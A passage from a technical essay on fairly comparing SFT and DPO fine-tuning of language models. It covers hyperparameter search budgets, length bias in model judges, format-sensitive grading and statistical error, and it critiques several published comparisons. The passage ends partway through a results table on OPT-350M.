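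*Pre-DPO* tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO at a fixed learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷, then tried four more learning rates with each of the two best values. This took 15 runs, compared with 35 for the full grid. The same procedure took 20 runs for SimPO. The best $\beta$ at one learning rate may not be the best overall, because lowering $\beta$ and raising the learning rate both let the model change more, so each can partly compensate for the other. For both base models in the study, DPO did best with a $\beta$ of 0.005, the lowest value tried, so an even lower value might have scored higher.

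Pre-DPO, the proposed method, also benefited from more hyperparameter search than the DPO baseline. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it scored 39.3, against 36.3 for one epoch of DPO and 35.2 for two. The two-epoch run uses as much computation as a single run of Pre-DPO, but Pre-DPO's reference model was already the best model from one search, and its second stage had separately tuned settings.

The two later studies both train Llama 3.2 3B with SFT on UltraChat and DPO on UltraFeedback. *Pre-DPO* reports 6.1 after SFT and 10.5 after DPO, a gain of 4.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues report 5.0 and 11.4, a gain of 6.4. Both teams tuned DPO's hyperparameters and kept SFT's fixed, but their estimates of the gain still differ by 2 points. Their different sampling temperatures may explain part of that difference.

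### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most thorough of these searches, using about 651 GPU-days. They tested eight preference losses with the same two stages, SFT and then preference training. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, normally include an SFT term and start from the base model. The team removed that term and added a $\beta$ to each, so that every method had the same kind of parameter to tune. On the 8-billion-parameter model, tuning the new $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

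The team planned to test at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss, but they dropped the lowest rate for DPO and the closely related IPO on the Llama models because scores had been falling as the rate fell. They also used only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model.

The table gives the results for that model, Llama 3.1 8B. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical prompts, with another model's answers as the baseline. The first four preference rows use pairwise losses, which depend on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The other preference rows use pointwise losses, which score each response separately. The number of settings follows from the ranges in the paper.

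| Training | Settings | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three | Arena-Hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1 | 10.3 | – | 2.6 (2.1 to 3.2) |
| SFT, then DPO | 18 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 (17.1 to 20.8) |
| SFT, then IPO | 18 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.6) |
| SFT, then SimPO | 7 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 (19.6 to 23.4) |
| SFT, then ORPO | 24 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 (18.9 to 22.9) |
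| SFT, then one of four pointwise losses | 24 to 36 | 20.8 to 23.2 | 20.3 to 22.8 | 13.5 to 17.3 |

The AlpacaEval scores of the preference methods have standard errors of roughly 0.8 points, so the 1.4-point gap between DPO and ORPO could easily be due to chance. The ranking also depends on whether methods are compared by their single best setting or by the mean of their three best. Of the four pairwise losses, ORPO has the highest single score but the lowest mean.

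All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, which would happen in only one of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. Trying more hyperparameter settings can't explain this, because SimPO was tuned over the fewest settings and still beat a pointwise loss tuned over 36 by more than 4 points. The separation was less clear on the 3-billion-parameter model, where all eight methods scored between 10.3 and 11.4. On a summarisation task, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons with reference summaries, and the other seven methods won between 87.2% and 92.6%.

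Several searches covered too narrow a range of learning rates. On Mistral 7B, six of the eight losses did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, and on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO did best at the highest. The flexibility of $\beta$ probably limits the effect on the scores, but they are still lower bounds on what each loss can achieve.

### How little these studies tuned SFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues did none of this tuning for SFT, using one learning rate and one epoch in every instruction-following run. This was reasonable for their purpose because all eight losses started from the same SFT checkpoint. But the lack of tuning matters when someone uses the first row of the table to measure DPO's advantage over SFT.

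A weak SFT stage could inflate that advantage, because it lowers the SFT score more than the score after DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the SFT stage with smaller portions of UltraChat and found that about 10% of the data was enough for the model to reach, after preference training, at least 95% of the score it reached with all the data. The final score therefore seems to depend only slightly on the quality of the SFT stage.

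One set of their runs is closer to a matched comparison because it uses UltraFeedback for both stages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.7 after SFT on the chosen responses and 23.4 after that same SFT followed by DPO on the full pairs. The standard errors are 0.43 and 0.85, which give 95% intervals of about 5.9 to 7.5 and 21.7 to 25.1. Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the 16.7-point gap.

The DPO arm used the same prompts and chosen responses as the SFT arm, but it also had a second stage of training and a search over its settings. Picking the best of 24 runs would add about 4 points if scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, so tuning noise is far too small to explain the gap between the arms. However, a badly chosen SFT learning rate could lower the SFT score by more than 4 points, and no run continued SFT on the chosen responses to control for the second stage.

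ORPO in its original form gives some idea of how much these differences matter. Like SFT, it starts from the base model, but it adds a penalty on the rejected responses to the SFT loss. Without an extra training stage, it scored 14.8, which is 8.1 points more than SFT. But Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 24 settings for ORPO, including runs of two epochs, and its best learning rate was 10⁻⁵, the highest in the grid and well above the 6 × 10⁻⁶ used for SFT. Running SFT over the same learning rates and epochs would take six runs and show how much of the 8.1 points comes from the rejected responses.

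Other results suggest that poor tuning only partly explains SFT's low score. In *Small-Margin Preferences*, SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses also scored very low on AlpacaEval. A better-tuned SFT run would probably narrow the 16.7-point gap without closing it.

The mathematics experiments leave the same question open. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 66.8% after SFT and 83.0% after DPO, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points across four evaluation seeds. The gap is too large to be evaluation noise, but the comparison is again between a fixed SFT stage and a further DPO stage for which the team had searched over the learning rate and $\beta$.

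### An equal search that includes imitation

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with best-of-N cloning, a method close to SFT, using the same nominal hyperparameter search for both. Best-of-N cloning draws several samples from the model, picks the best and trains the model to imitate it. DPO was run online, so both methods could learn from the model's own output.

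For each of 17 algorithms, Spangher and colleagues planned to try three values of three hyperparameters, giving 27 combinations per algorithm. All the algorithms shared two hyperparameters, the learning rate and the weight of a KL penalty, while the third depended on the method, such as the number of samples for cloning or a regularisation weight for DPO. They selected runs using a reward score and ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. A larger model then compared the selected runs, on 200 prompts, with the SFT model from which all the algorithms had started. Because this final judge was different from the scores used for selection, the reported win rates are less inflated by chance than the best AlpacaEval score from several runs.

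| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |

With a comparable hyperparameter search, imitation tied with DPO on summarisation, and DPO led by 11 points on the other task. With 200 prompts, that lead is a little over two standard errors if the two win rates are independent. The exact margin deserves little weight, because the judge was right only about 70% of the time and the model had 2 billion parameters.

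Even here, the searches weren't perfectly equal. The stated learning rates were 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, but the paper lists 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the best rate for several methods, including cloning in one setting. DPO did best at 10⁻⁷, the lowest stated rate, in all three settings.

### Reward-against-KL curves

An alternative to picking the best run for each method is to plot every run, with KL divergence from the starting model on the horizontal axis and reward or test score on the vertical axis. The upper edge of each method's points shows the best score it reaches at a given KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues compared methods this way in 2023, using the sweep described earlier.

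The plot removes the need to decide which $\beta$ in one loss corresponds to which $\beta$ in another. Matching them is difficult because, as Gorbatovski and colleagues note, a high $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the starting model with DPO but not with odds-based losses such as ORPO. For SFT, which has no $\beta$, varying the learning rate and number of epochs can trace the curve.

Suppose SFT reaches a score of 6 at a KL of 2 and never does better, while DPO reaches 5 at a KL of 2 and 9 at a KL of 10. SFT is then better if the model should change little, and DPO is better if more change is acceptable. Reporting only the best score, DPO's 9, would omit SFT's advantage at a KL of 2. If one method's curve is above the other's at every KL, no choice of $\beta$ within the tested range reverses the result.

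Gorbatovski and colleagues drew such curves for their eight losses, but not for SFT. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses reached higher scores than the pointwise ones.

Unequal search budgets can still bias a comparison of curves. The upper edge is a maximum at every distance, so a method with more runs tends to get a higher edge. Both methods need similar numbers of points, and they must start from the same checkpoint for their KL values to be comparable.

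### Expected best score against number of trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how good a method's best result is likely to be after one trial, two trials and so on. The calculation uses validation scores that the search has already produced. If $B$ trials gave the scores $v_1\le v_2\le\dots\le v_B$, the estimate for $n$ trials is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\text{best of }n]=\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right].$$

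The bracket is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn at random from the list with replacement. Suppose four trials of SFT scored 50, 51, 52 and 53, and four trials of DPO scored 40, 46, 52 and 60.

| Trials | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 53.6 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 57.1 |

SFT is the better choice with a single run, and DPO is better with two or more. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in a real comparison of text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple model, had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network overtook it with more.

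The method assumes that each trial is a random draw from the range of settings. Grid searches don't draw settings at random, so the method doesn't strictly apply to most of the DPO searches above. The result also always depends on the range. Adding values of $\beta$ that work badly would lower DPO's curve without changing the best performance DPO can reach.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low. In the example, it gives 57.1 for the best of four DPO trials, although the highest of the four scores is 60. Averaging the best score over every possible subset of trials, without repeating a trial, corrects this. For two trials of DPO, averaging over every possible pair gives 55.0 instead of 53.6. But *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and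 colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better, which suggests that low variance is important. Publishing the score of every trial lets readers calculate either version.

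## Measuring the difference without bias from length, format or chance

Even if an SFT arm and a DPO arm share a checkpoint, a dataset, a budget and an equally thorough hyperparameter search, the measured difference between them can still be wrong. The judge may prefer the model that writes longer answers, or the grader may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. A gap of a few points can also come from the choice of test questions or from one lucky training run.

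### How DPO changes the length of answers

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset. On average, the chosen responses were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in dialogue and 8% longer in summarisation, yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as either. Lower values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. In dialogue, the length almost doubled within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate with GPT-4 as judge peaked in the same period. Further training made the answers longer still but did not raise the win rate.

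DPO is sensitive to length partly because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out. If the log-probability of every token rises by 0.1, the total rises by 10 for a 100-token response and by 30 for a 300-token response. The total also falls further for a long rejected response when its tokens become less likely, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether answers get longer or shorter.

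Whether DPO makes answers longer or shorter depends largely on the pairs. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a study of how to make a model's writing sound less artificial, the chosen response was shorter in 68% of the pairs with a consistent verdict. DPO on this data cut the median answer to 75 characters, compared with 151 after an earlier run on fewer pairs. The labels can also affect length even when the responses stay the same. When Geng and colleagues replaced their size-based labels with GPT-4o's verdicts, the trained model's answers were about 200 characters longer.

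DPO can also shorten answers while improving them. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO reduced an SFT model's average answer on Arena-Hard from 1,254 tokens to 921, and the win rate rose from 9.9% to 38.5%. Because the answers got shorter, a judge's bias toward long answers can't explain the gain.

### How much judges favour long answers

Dubois and colleagues used AlpacaEval to compare GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when instructed to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons against the ordinary ones, and the detailed answers won 64.3%. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

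*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by showing judges an answer beside a padded version of it. On an index where zero means no preference, three of the five judges preferred the padded version, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while a Claude model slightly preferred the unpadded one (−0.12).

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a more reassuring result about length. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answers with human ratings, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. However, the study used only one set of judging instructions, and a correlation across unrelated answers separates length from quality less well than padding does. A team using a new judge or new instructions should therefore run its own padding test. The study also found two judges that gave highly repeatable verdicts but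 still favoured whichever answer appeared in a particular position, so the judge should see every pair in both orders.

### What length-controlled win rates adjust

To compute a length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer are

$$\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}.$$

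The first term captures overall strength. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Tanh flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. The third term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all instructions.

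Suppose the first and third terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.6, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then $0.6\times\tanh(1)=0.46$, and the predicted win probability is 51%. Without the length term, the probability is 40%.

This adjustment narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range across the two instructions to 41.9%–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

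*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives both kinds of score for an SFT model and a DPO model.

| | Average answer length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 956 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| DPO | 1,713 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| DPO's lead | 757 | 10.1 | 8.5 |

Correcting for length raises both scores because both models write shorter answers than the baseline, whose answers average 2,049 characters on the leaderboard. SFT's score rises more because its answers are the shortest. If the regression is right, length accounts for only 1.6 points of DPO's 10.1-point lead.

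The regression can also overcorrect. A longer answer may be better because it covers something a shorter one omits, and the adjustment removes that advantage along with the judge's bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares automatic scores with human verdicts on different styles of GPT-4 answer. Human judges preferred the concise answers in 10.8% of comparisons, while the raw automatic score was 16.0% and the length-controlled score 35.2%. They preferred answers written for higher quality in 66.7% of comparisons, while the raw score was 70.2% and the length-controlled score 49.4%. The raw score was closer to the human one both times, although people may share some of the judge's preference for length.

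The adjustment is also weaker when the two models' answer lengths barely overlap. If DPO's answers are almost always longer than the baseline's, the data contain little evidence about how the judge would treat shorter ones, so the regression has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Adjusted scores also remain somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

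The most direct way to compare SFT with DPO is to show the judge both arms' answers to the same prompt and fit the length term to the difference in length between them. The results should include average lengths and both the raw and adjusted win rates. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports both kinds of score for Arena-Hard, with error bars. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) checks for length bias without regression by recomputing the win rate on only those prompts where the two answers are within 25% of each other in length. Those prompts may not be typical, so this check works better as a supplement to the full results than as a replacement.

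### Correct answers in the wrong format

On benchmarks such as GSM8K, a program has to find the final answer in the model's response before checking it. A strict grader accepts the answer only in the requested format, such as a last line that begins with "Answer:". If a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right and puts a share $f$ of those right answers in the requested format, its strict score is $a\times f$.

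Suppose the SFT and DPO models both get 60% of the questions right, but SFT follows the requested format in 95% of its right answers and DPO in 80%. Under strict scoring, which counts only right answers in that format, they score 57% and 48%, a nine-point gap even though they are equally good at mathematics. SFT has an advantage if every demonstration ends with the requested line. DPO gets little signal about the format when both responses in a preference pair end with the same kind of line.

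Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured how large this effect can be when they used SFT to make several models reason in Greek. In mathematics, their Qwen model's score fell from 92.9% to 83.3%, while the share of answers without the requested final line rose from 3.3% to 18.2%. Among answers that contained the line, the score was 96.0% before SFT and 95.8% after. That comparison is not quite fair, because a model may omit the line more often on hard questions. Asking the same questions again in a more constrained format is a cleaner test. When they did this for commonsense questions, a 3.0-point loss that had appeared in all 12 fine-tuned models became a 1.7-point gain.

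A comparison of SFT and DPO should report a strict score, a lenient score that accepts a correct answer in any format, and the share of answers that follow the format. If one arm leads only on the strict score, it has learned the format better. This is useful when other software has to read the output, but it doesn't show better reasoning. If the lenient grader accepts the right number anywhere in the text, a long answer is more likely to contain it by accident, so someone should read a sample of the answers that only the lenient grader accepts.

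### Chance in the test questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its designers could have asked. For right-or-wrong scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1319}}=0.0138,$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 1.9 points. A 3-point lead would then have a 95% interval of nearly 4 points either way.

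But both arms answer the same questions, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Pairing the results by question removes much of this shared variation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

Suppose that SFT solves 660 of the problems and DPO solves 700.

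| | DPO right | DPO wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SFT right | 530 | 130 |
| SFT wrong | 170 | 489 |

DPO leads by 40 problems, or 3.0 points. The two models' results on each question have a correlation of about 0.55. Accounting for this reduces the standard error of the lead from 1.9 to 1.3 points, and the 95% interval narrows from (−0.8, 6.8) to (0.5, 5.6). The calculation requires the results for each question, so readers can't repeat it if a paper publishes only the two totals.

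Sampling several answers to each question reduces the error further. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The analysis must average the ten answers and count each question once. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.

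### Chance in the training run

The paired standard error applies to two particular checkpoints. Retraining both arms with new seeds would change the scores, and adding test questions would not reduce that variation.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one SFT configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Scores vary much less in other setups. On GSM8K, Li found standard deviations of about 0.6 points for both SFT and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but about 2 points for DPO at 3 billion.

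With $k$ training runs per arm, the two sources of error combine roughly as

$$\text{SE}^2=\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{SFT}}^2+\sigma_{\text{DPO}}^2}{k},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. (This overstates the error a little, because the paired figure already includes some noise from the individual runs.) For the GSM8K example, the formula gives these standard errors in points:

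| Standard deviation between seeds, both arms | One run per arm | Five runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

DPO's 3-point lead is a little over two standard errors in the best case and less than half a standard error in the worst. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that each arm would need about 40 seeds to reliably detect a 3.2-point difference at their level of variation.

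Pairing results by seed can also help show whether a gain is due to chance in training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a study of models that describe their own internal states, ran SFT and then DPO with five seeds and calculated DPO's gain within each seed. The gain in one of the two scores averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across seeds. Chance in training is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement, but the study only compared models before and after DPO, with no arm that continued SFT instead.

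### Several comparisons at once

If SFT and DPO were equally good on ten independent benchmarks, tests at the 5% level would still show a significant difference on at least one of them 40% of the time, since $1-0.95^{10}=0.40$. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each benchmark would need a p-value below .005. Choosing one main benchmark in advance also avoids most of the problem.

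The number of tests grows quickly as more models are compared. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions, which makes 15 pairs. The analysis supports claims about their ranking only when it both pairs the scores by question and corrects for the number of comparisons. Reporting only the best hyperparameter setting creates a bias similar to that from uncorrected comparisons.

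### Three judgments on each of 150 prompts

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* has several of these problems. Experts in Islamic ethics and law produced about 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 preference pairs. The team trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The Baseline used ordinary SFT and DPO data, SFT-Only added the new demonstrations, and SFT+DPO added the new preference pairs as well. Despite the names, all three models went through DPO. Comparing SFT-Only with SFT+DPO therefore measures the effect of the extra preference data, not the effect of the DPO loss.

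Three assessors judged the models' answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, giving 450 judgments for each of these comparisons.

| Comparison | First model wins | Second model wins | Tie | Both fail | p-value by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-Only against Baseline | 51.3% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 14.4% | < .001 |
| SFT+DPO against SFT-Only | 28.0% | 20.9% | 36.4% | 14.7% | .166 |

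Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the first result, but length might explain part of it. SFT-Only's answers averaged 340 words and the Baseline's 152, and longer answers were more likely to win. The assessors were told to reward completeness, so the extra length may be partly a real improvement. Length can't explain the second result, because SFT+DPO's answers averaged 335 words.

The 450 judgments are not independent, because all three assessors read the same two answers to each prompt. If one answer contains an invented quotation, it may lose all three comparisons. With $m$ judgments per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the variance of the average is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what independent judgments would give. If the assessors always agreed, three judgments would be no more informative than one, and an analysis that treated them as independent would understate the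 standard error by a factor of 1.7.

In the second comparison, SFT+DPO won 126 of the 220 judgments that named a winner. Treating these as independent gives a one-sided p-value of about .02, which would usually count as significant. The paper took the majority verdict on each prompt and got a one-sided p-value of .166. This avoids counting each prompt three times but discards the quarter of prompts that had no majority. The assessors agreed only slightly more often than chance on this comparison, so their judgments of the same prompt may have been close to independent. Averaging the three judgments for each prompt would use all of the data and might give a p-value nearer .02.

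Even then, the result might not hold for other assessors. One of the study's three assessors saw no advantage for SFT+DPO, while the other two preferred it by 13 and 9 points. The study also trained each model only once.

Even if .166 is the correct p-value, it does not show that the two models are equally good. SFT+DPO leads by 7.1 points. If the assessors' judgments had been perfectly correlated, the standard error would be 5.7 points and the 95% interval would run from −4 to 18 points, which includes both no benefit and a large one.

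A claim of equality needs an equivalence test. The experimenter decides in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its margins before testing. With a margin of 5 points and judgments as varied as these, an experiment would need roughly 1,700 prompts with one judgment each to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good models are equivalent.

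## Why published comparisons disagree

Four recent studies comparing SFT and DPO reach different conclusions. One finds that the better method depends on model size, another that SFT is better, a third that the answer depends on the task, and the fourth that the choice hardly matters. For each study, it is useful to ask what differed between the SFT and DPO arms besides the loss, which method each difference favoured, and how much of the conclusion still holds after accounting for these differences.

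### A reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K problems and describes the experiment as a controlled comparison in which only the loss varies. Each model's score is the percentage of test problems it solved.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
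| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |

Li concludes that the ranking of SFT and DPO reverses with model size. But SFT was trained on GSM8K's reference solutions while DPO used self-generated pairs, and this difference in data alone could shift the advantage towards DPO as the model grows. Running SFT on the chosen responses from the self-generated pairs would have tested this.

All the methods shared a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. That is within the range where tuned DPO runs do best, but lower than the SFT rates in *SimPO*, *Pre-DPO* and the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The shared rate therefore probably put SFT at a disadvantage. SFT still won at 1.5 billion parameters, so the low rate can't explain its lead there.

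At 7 billion parameters the problem is probably worse, because Li switched to LoRA and kept the same learning rate. In the learning-rate sweeps in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* describes keeping the old rate as a common mistake. By the tenfold rule of thumb, SFT with LoRA would need a rate 20 to 200 times higher than the one Li used, and DPO a rate 3 to 10 times higher. The 7-billion-parameter SFT model gained only 0.6 points over its starting score, which is consistent with its being barely trained.

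One of Li's controls counts against this explanation. At 3 billion parameters, SFT scored 18.0 with LoRA and 18.4 with full fine-tuning at the same rate, so LoRA did not seem to lag. I'm not sure how far to trust that control. Before a software fault was corrected, the full SFT run had also scored 18.04, and SimPO scored 6.90 with both methods. LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore solved exactly the same number of test problems for two of the three losses (238 for SFT and 91 for SimPO). That may be coincidence, and the DPO scores did differ, but it would be worth checking that the LoRA setting took effect in those runs.

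### Format, scale and seeds in the same study

The main scores come from a strict grader. Li also reports a lenient score for the original runs.

| | Strict: SFT | Strict: DPO | Lenient: SFT | Lenient: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 54.7 | 51.2 | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| 3B | 18.0 | 16.5 | 44.3 | 42.9 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 85.0 |

Lenient grading cuts DPO's lead at 7 billion parameters from 7.4 points to 4.7, so format accounts for about a third of the lead, but the reversal remains.

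Whether training improved the 3-billion-parameter model depends on how strictly it is graded. The untrained model scores 10.7 on the strict measure and 62.9 on the lenient one. Training raised the strict score but lowered the lenient score by 19 points with SFT and 20 with DPO.

Published scores for the same family also suggest that much of the training gain came from recovering ability the models already had. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model a score of 91.6 on GSM8K before any further training, which is higher than every 7-billion-parameter result in Li. The pretrained 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models score 68.5 and 79.1 with no instruction tuning. The prompts and graders differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the starting scores of 31.2 and 10.7 are so much lower that they can hardly reflect the models' mathematical ability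 alone.

Li also credits scale with the whole rise in scores from 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is 67.9 points for DPO and 58.4 for SFT with LoRA at both sizes. Most of that rise was there before training. If $B$ is the starting score and $G$ is the gain from training, then

$$S_{7\text{B}}-S_{3\text{B}}=(B_{7\text{B}}-B_{3\text{B}})+(G_{7\text{B}}-G_{3\text{B}}).$$

The starting score rose by 65.1 points from the smaller size to the larger. The gain from DPO grew by 2.7 points (from 5.3 to 8.0), while the gain from SFT shrank by 6.8 (from 7.4 to 0.6). Only the resulting 9.5-point shift in DPO's favour concerns the difference between the methods. The rise in the starting score is largely due to format, since the smaller size already scored 62.9 under lenient scoring.

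The software fault that made different seeds produce identical runs also affects the error bars. Li reports zero spread for SFT and DPO at 7 billion parameters and repeated only the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter runs after fixing the fault, so the 7-billion-parameter result is effectively one run per method. DPO's 7.4-point lead has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the sampling of test questions alone. If scores also vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error rises to about 3.2 points, and the lead is a little over two standard errors from zero.

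The result at 1.5 billion parameters is more reliable than the one at 3 billion. At 1.5 billion, three working seeds gave SFT scores of 53.9 to 55.2 and DPO scores of 48.2 to 49.6. At 3 billion, DPO has only two seeds, which scored 16.45 and 12.43. The reported standard deviation of 2.0 for those two scores was calculated by dividing by the number of runs. The usual estimate, which divides by one fewer, is 2.8.

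### Can five seeds detect a one-point effect?

Li ranks design choices by how much they matter and puts the choice of loss function last, at about 1 point. The evidence is a test of 20 DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, in which no variant significantly beat ordinary DPO. Li states that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 1 point or more.

The arithmetic doesn't bear this out. With a spread of 2 points between seeds, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of

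$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx1.26\ \text{points},$$

so a true 1-point effect is smaller than one standard error.

| Test | Chance of detecting a 1-point effect | Effect needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison at the 5% level | About 10% | About 4 points |
| With the study's correction for 19 comparisons | About 1% | About 7 points |

The spread for ordinary DPO in this experiment was 2.3 points, slightly more than assumed here. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but the difference was still not significant in the corrected test. The experiment therefore can't rule out gains of several points. The 1-point figure also appears to predate the seed fix. In the main comparison, the gap between DPO and its close relative IPO was 1.2 points before the fix and 3.2 after it.

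Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, because of the same software fault. Yet every variant has a nonzero spread in test accuracy. The models always picked the most likely token, so identical models should have given identical answers, and it is unclear what the spreads for those 12 variants measure.

On other benchmarks, the gap between SFT and DPO disappears. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 27.0 on MATH and DPO scored 26.5, which is well within chance. Their averages on three general reasoning benchmarks were 59.1 and 59.2, compared with 59.3 for the untrained model. Li takes this as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the training task, particularly for format-sensitive problems. That seems right, and it makes the headline finding much narrower. On GSM8K, SFT on reference solutions beat DPO on self-generated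 pairs for a small model, and the reverse happened once for a larger model whose SFT run may have barely trained.

### A small model that first had to learn to answer

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* trained OPT-350M on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. SFT used only the chosen responses and DPO used the pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so both methods drew on the same dataset. A reward model scored the answers to 50 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts, and each answer passed or failed according to a cut-off score.

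| | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
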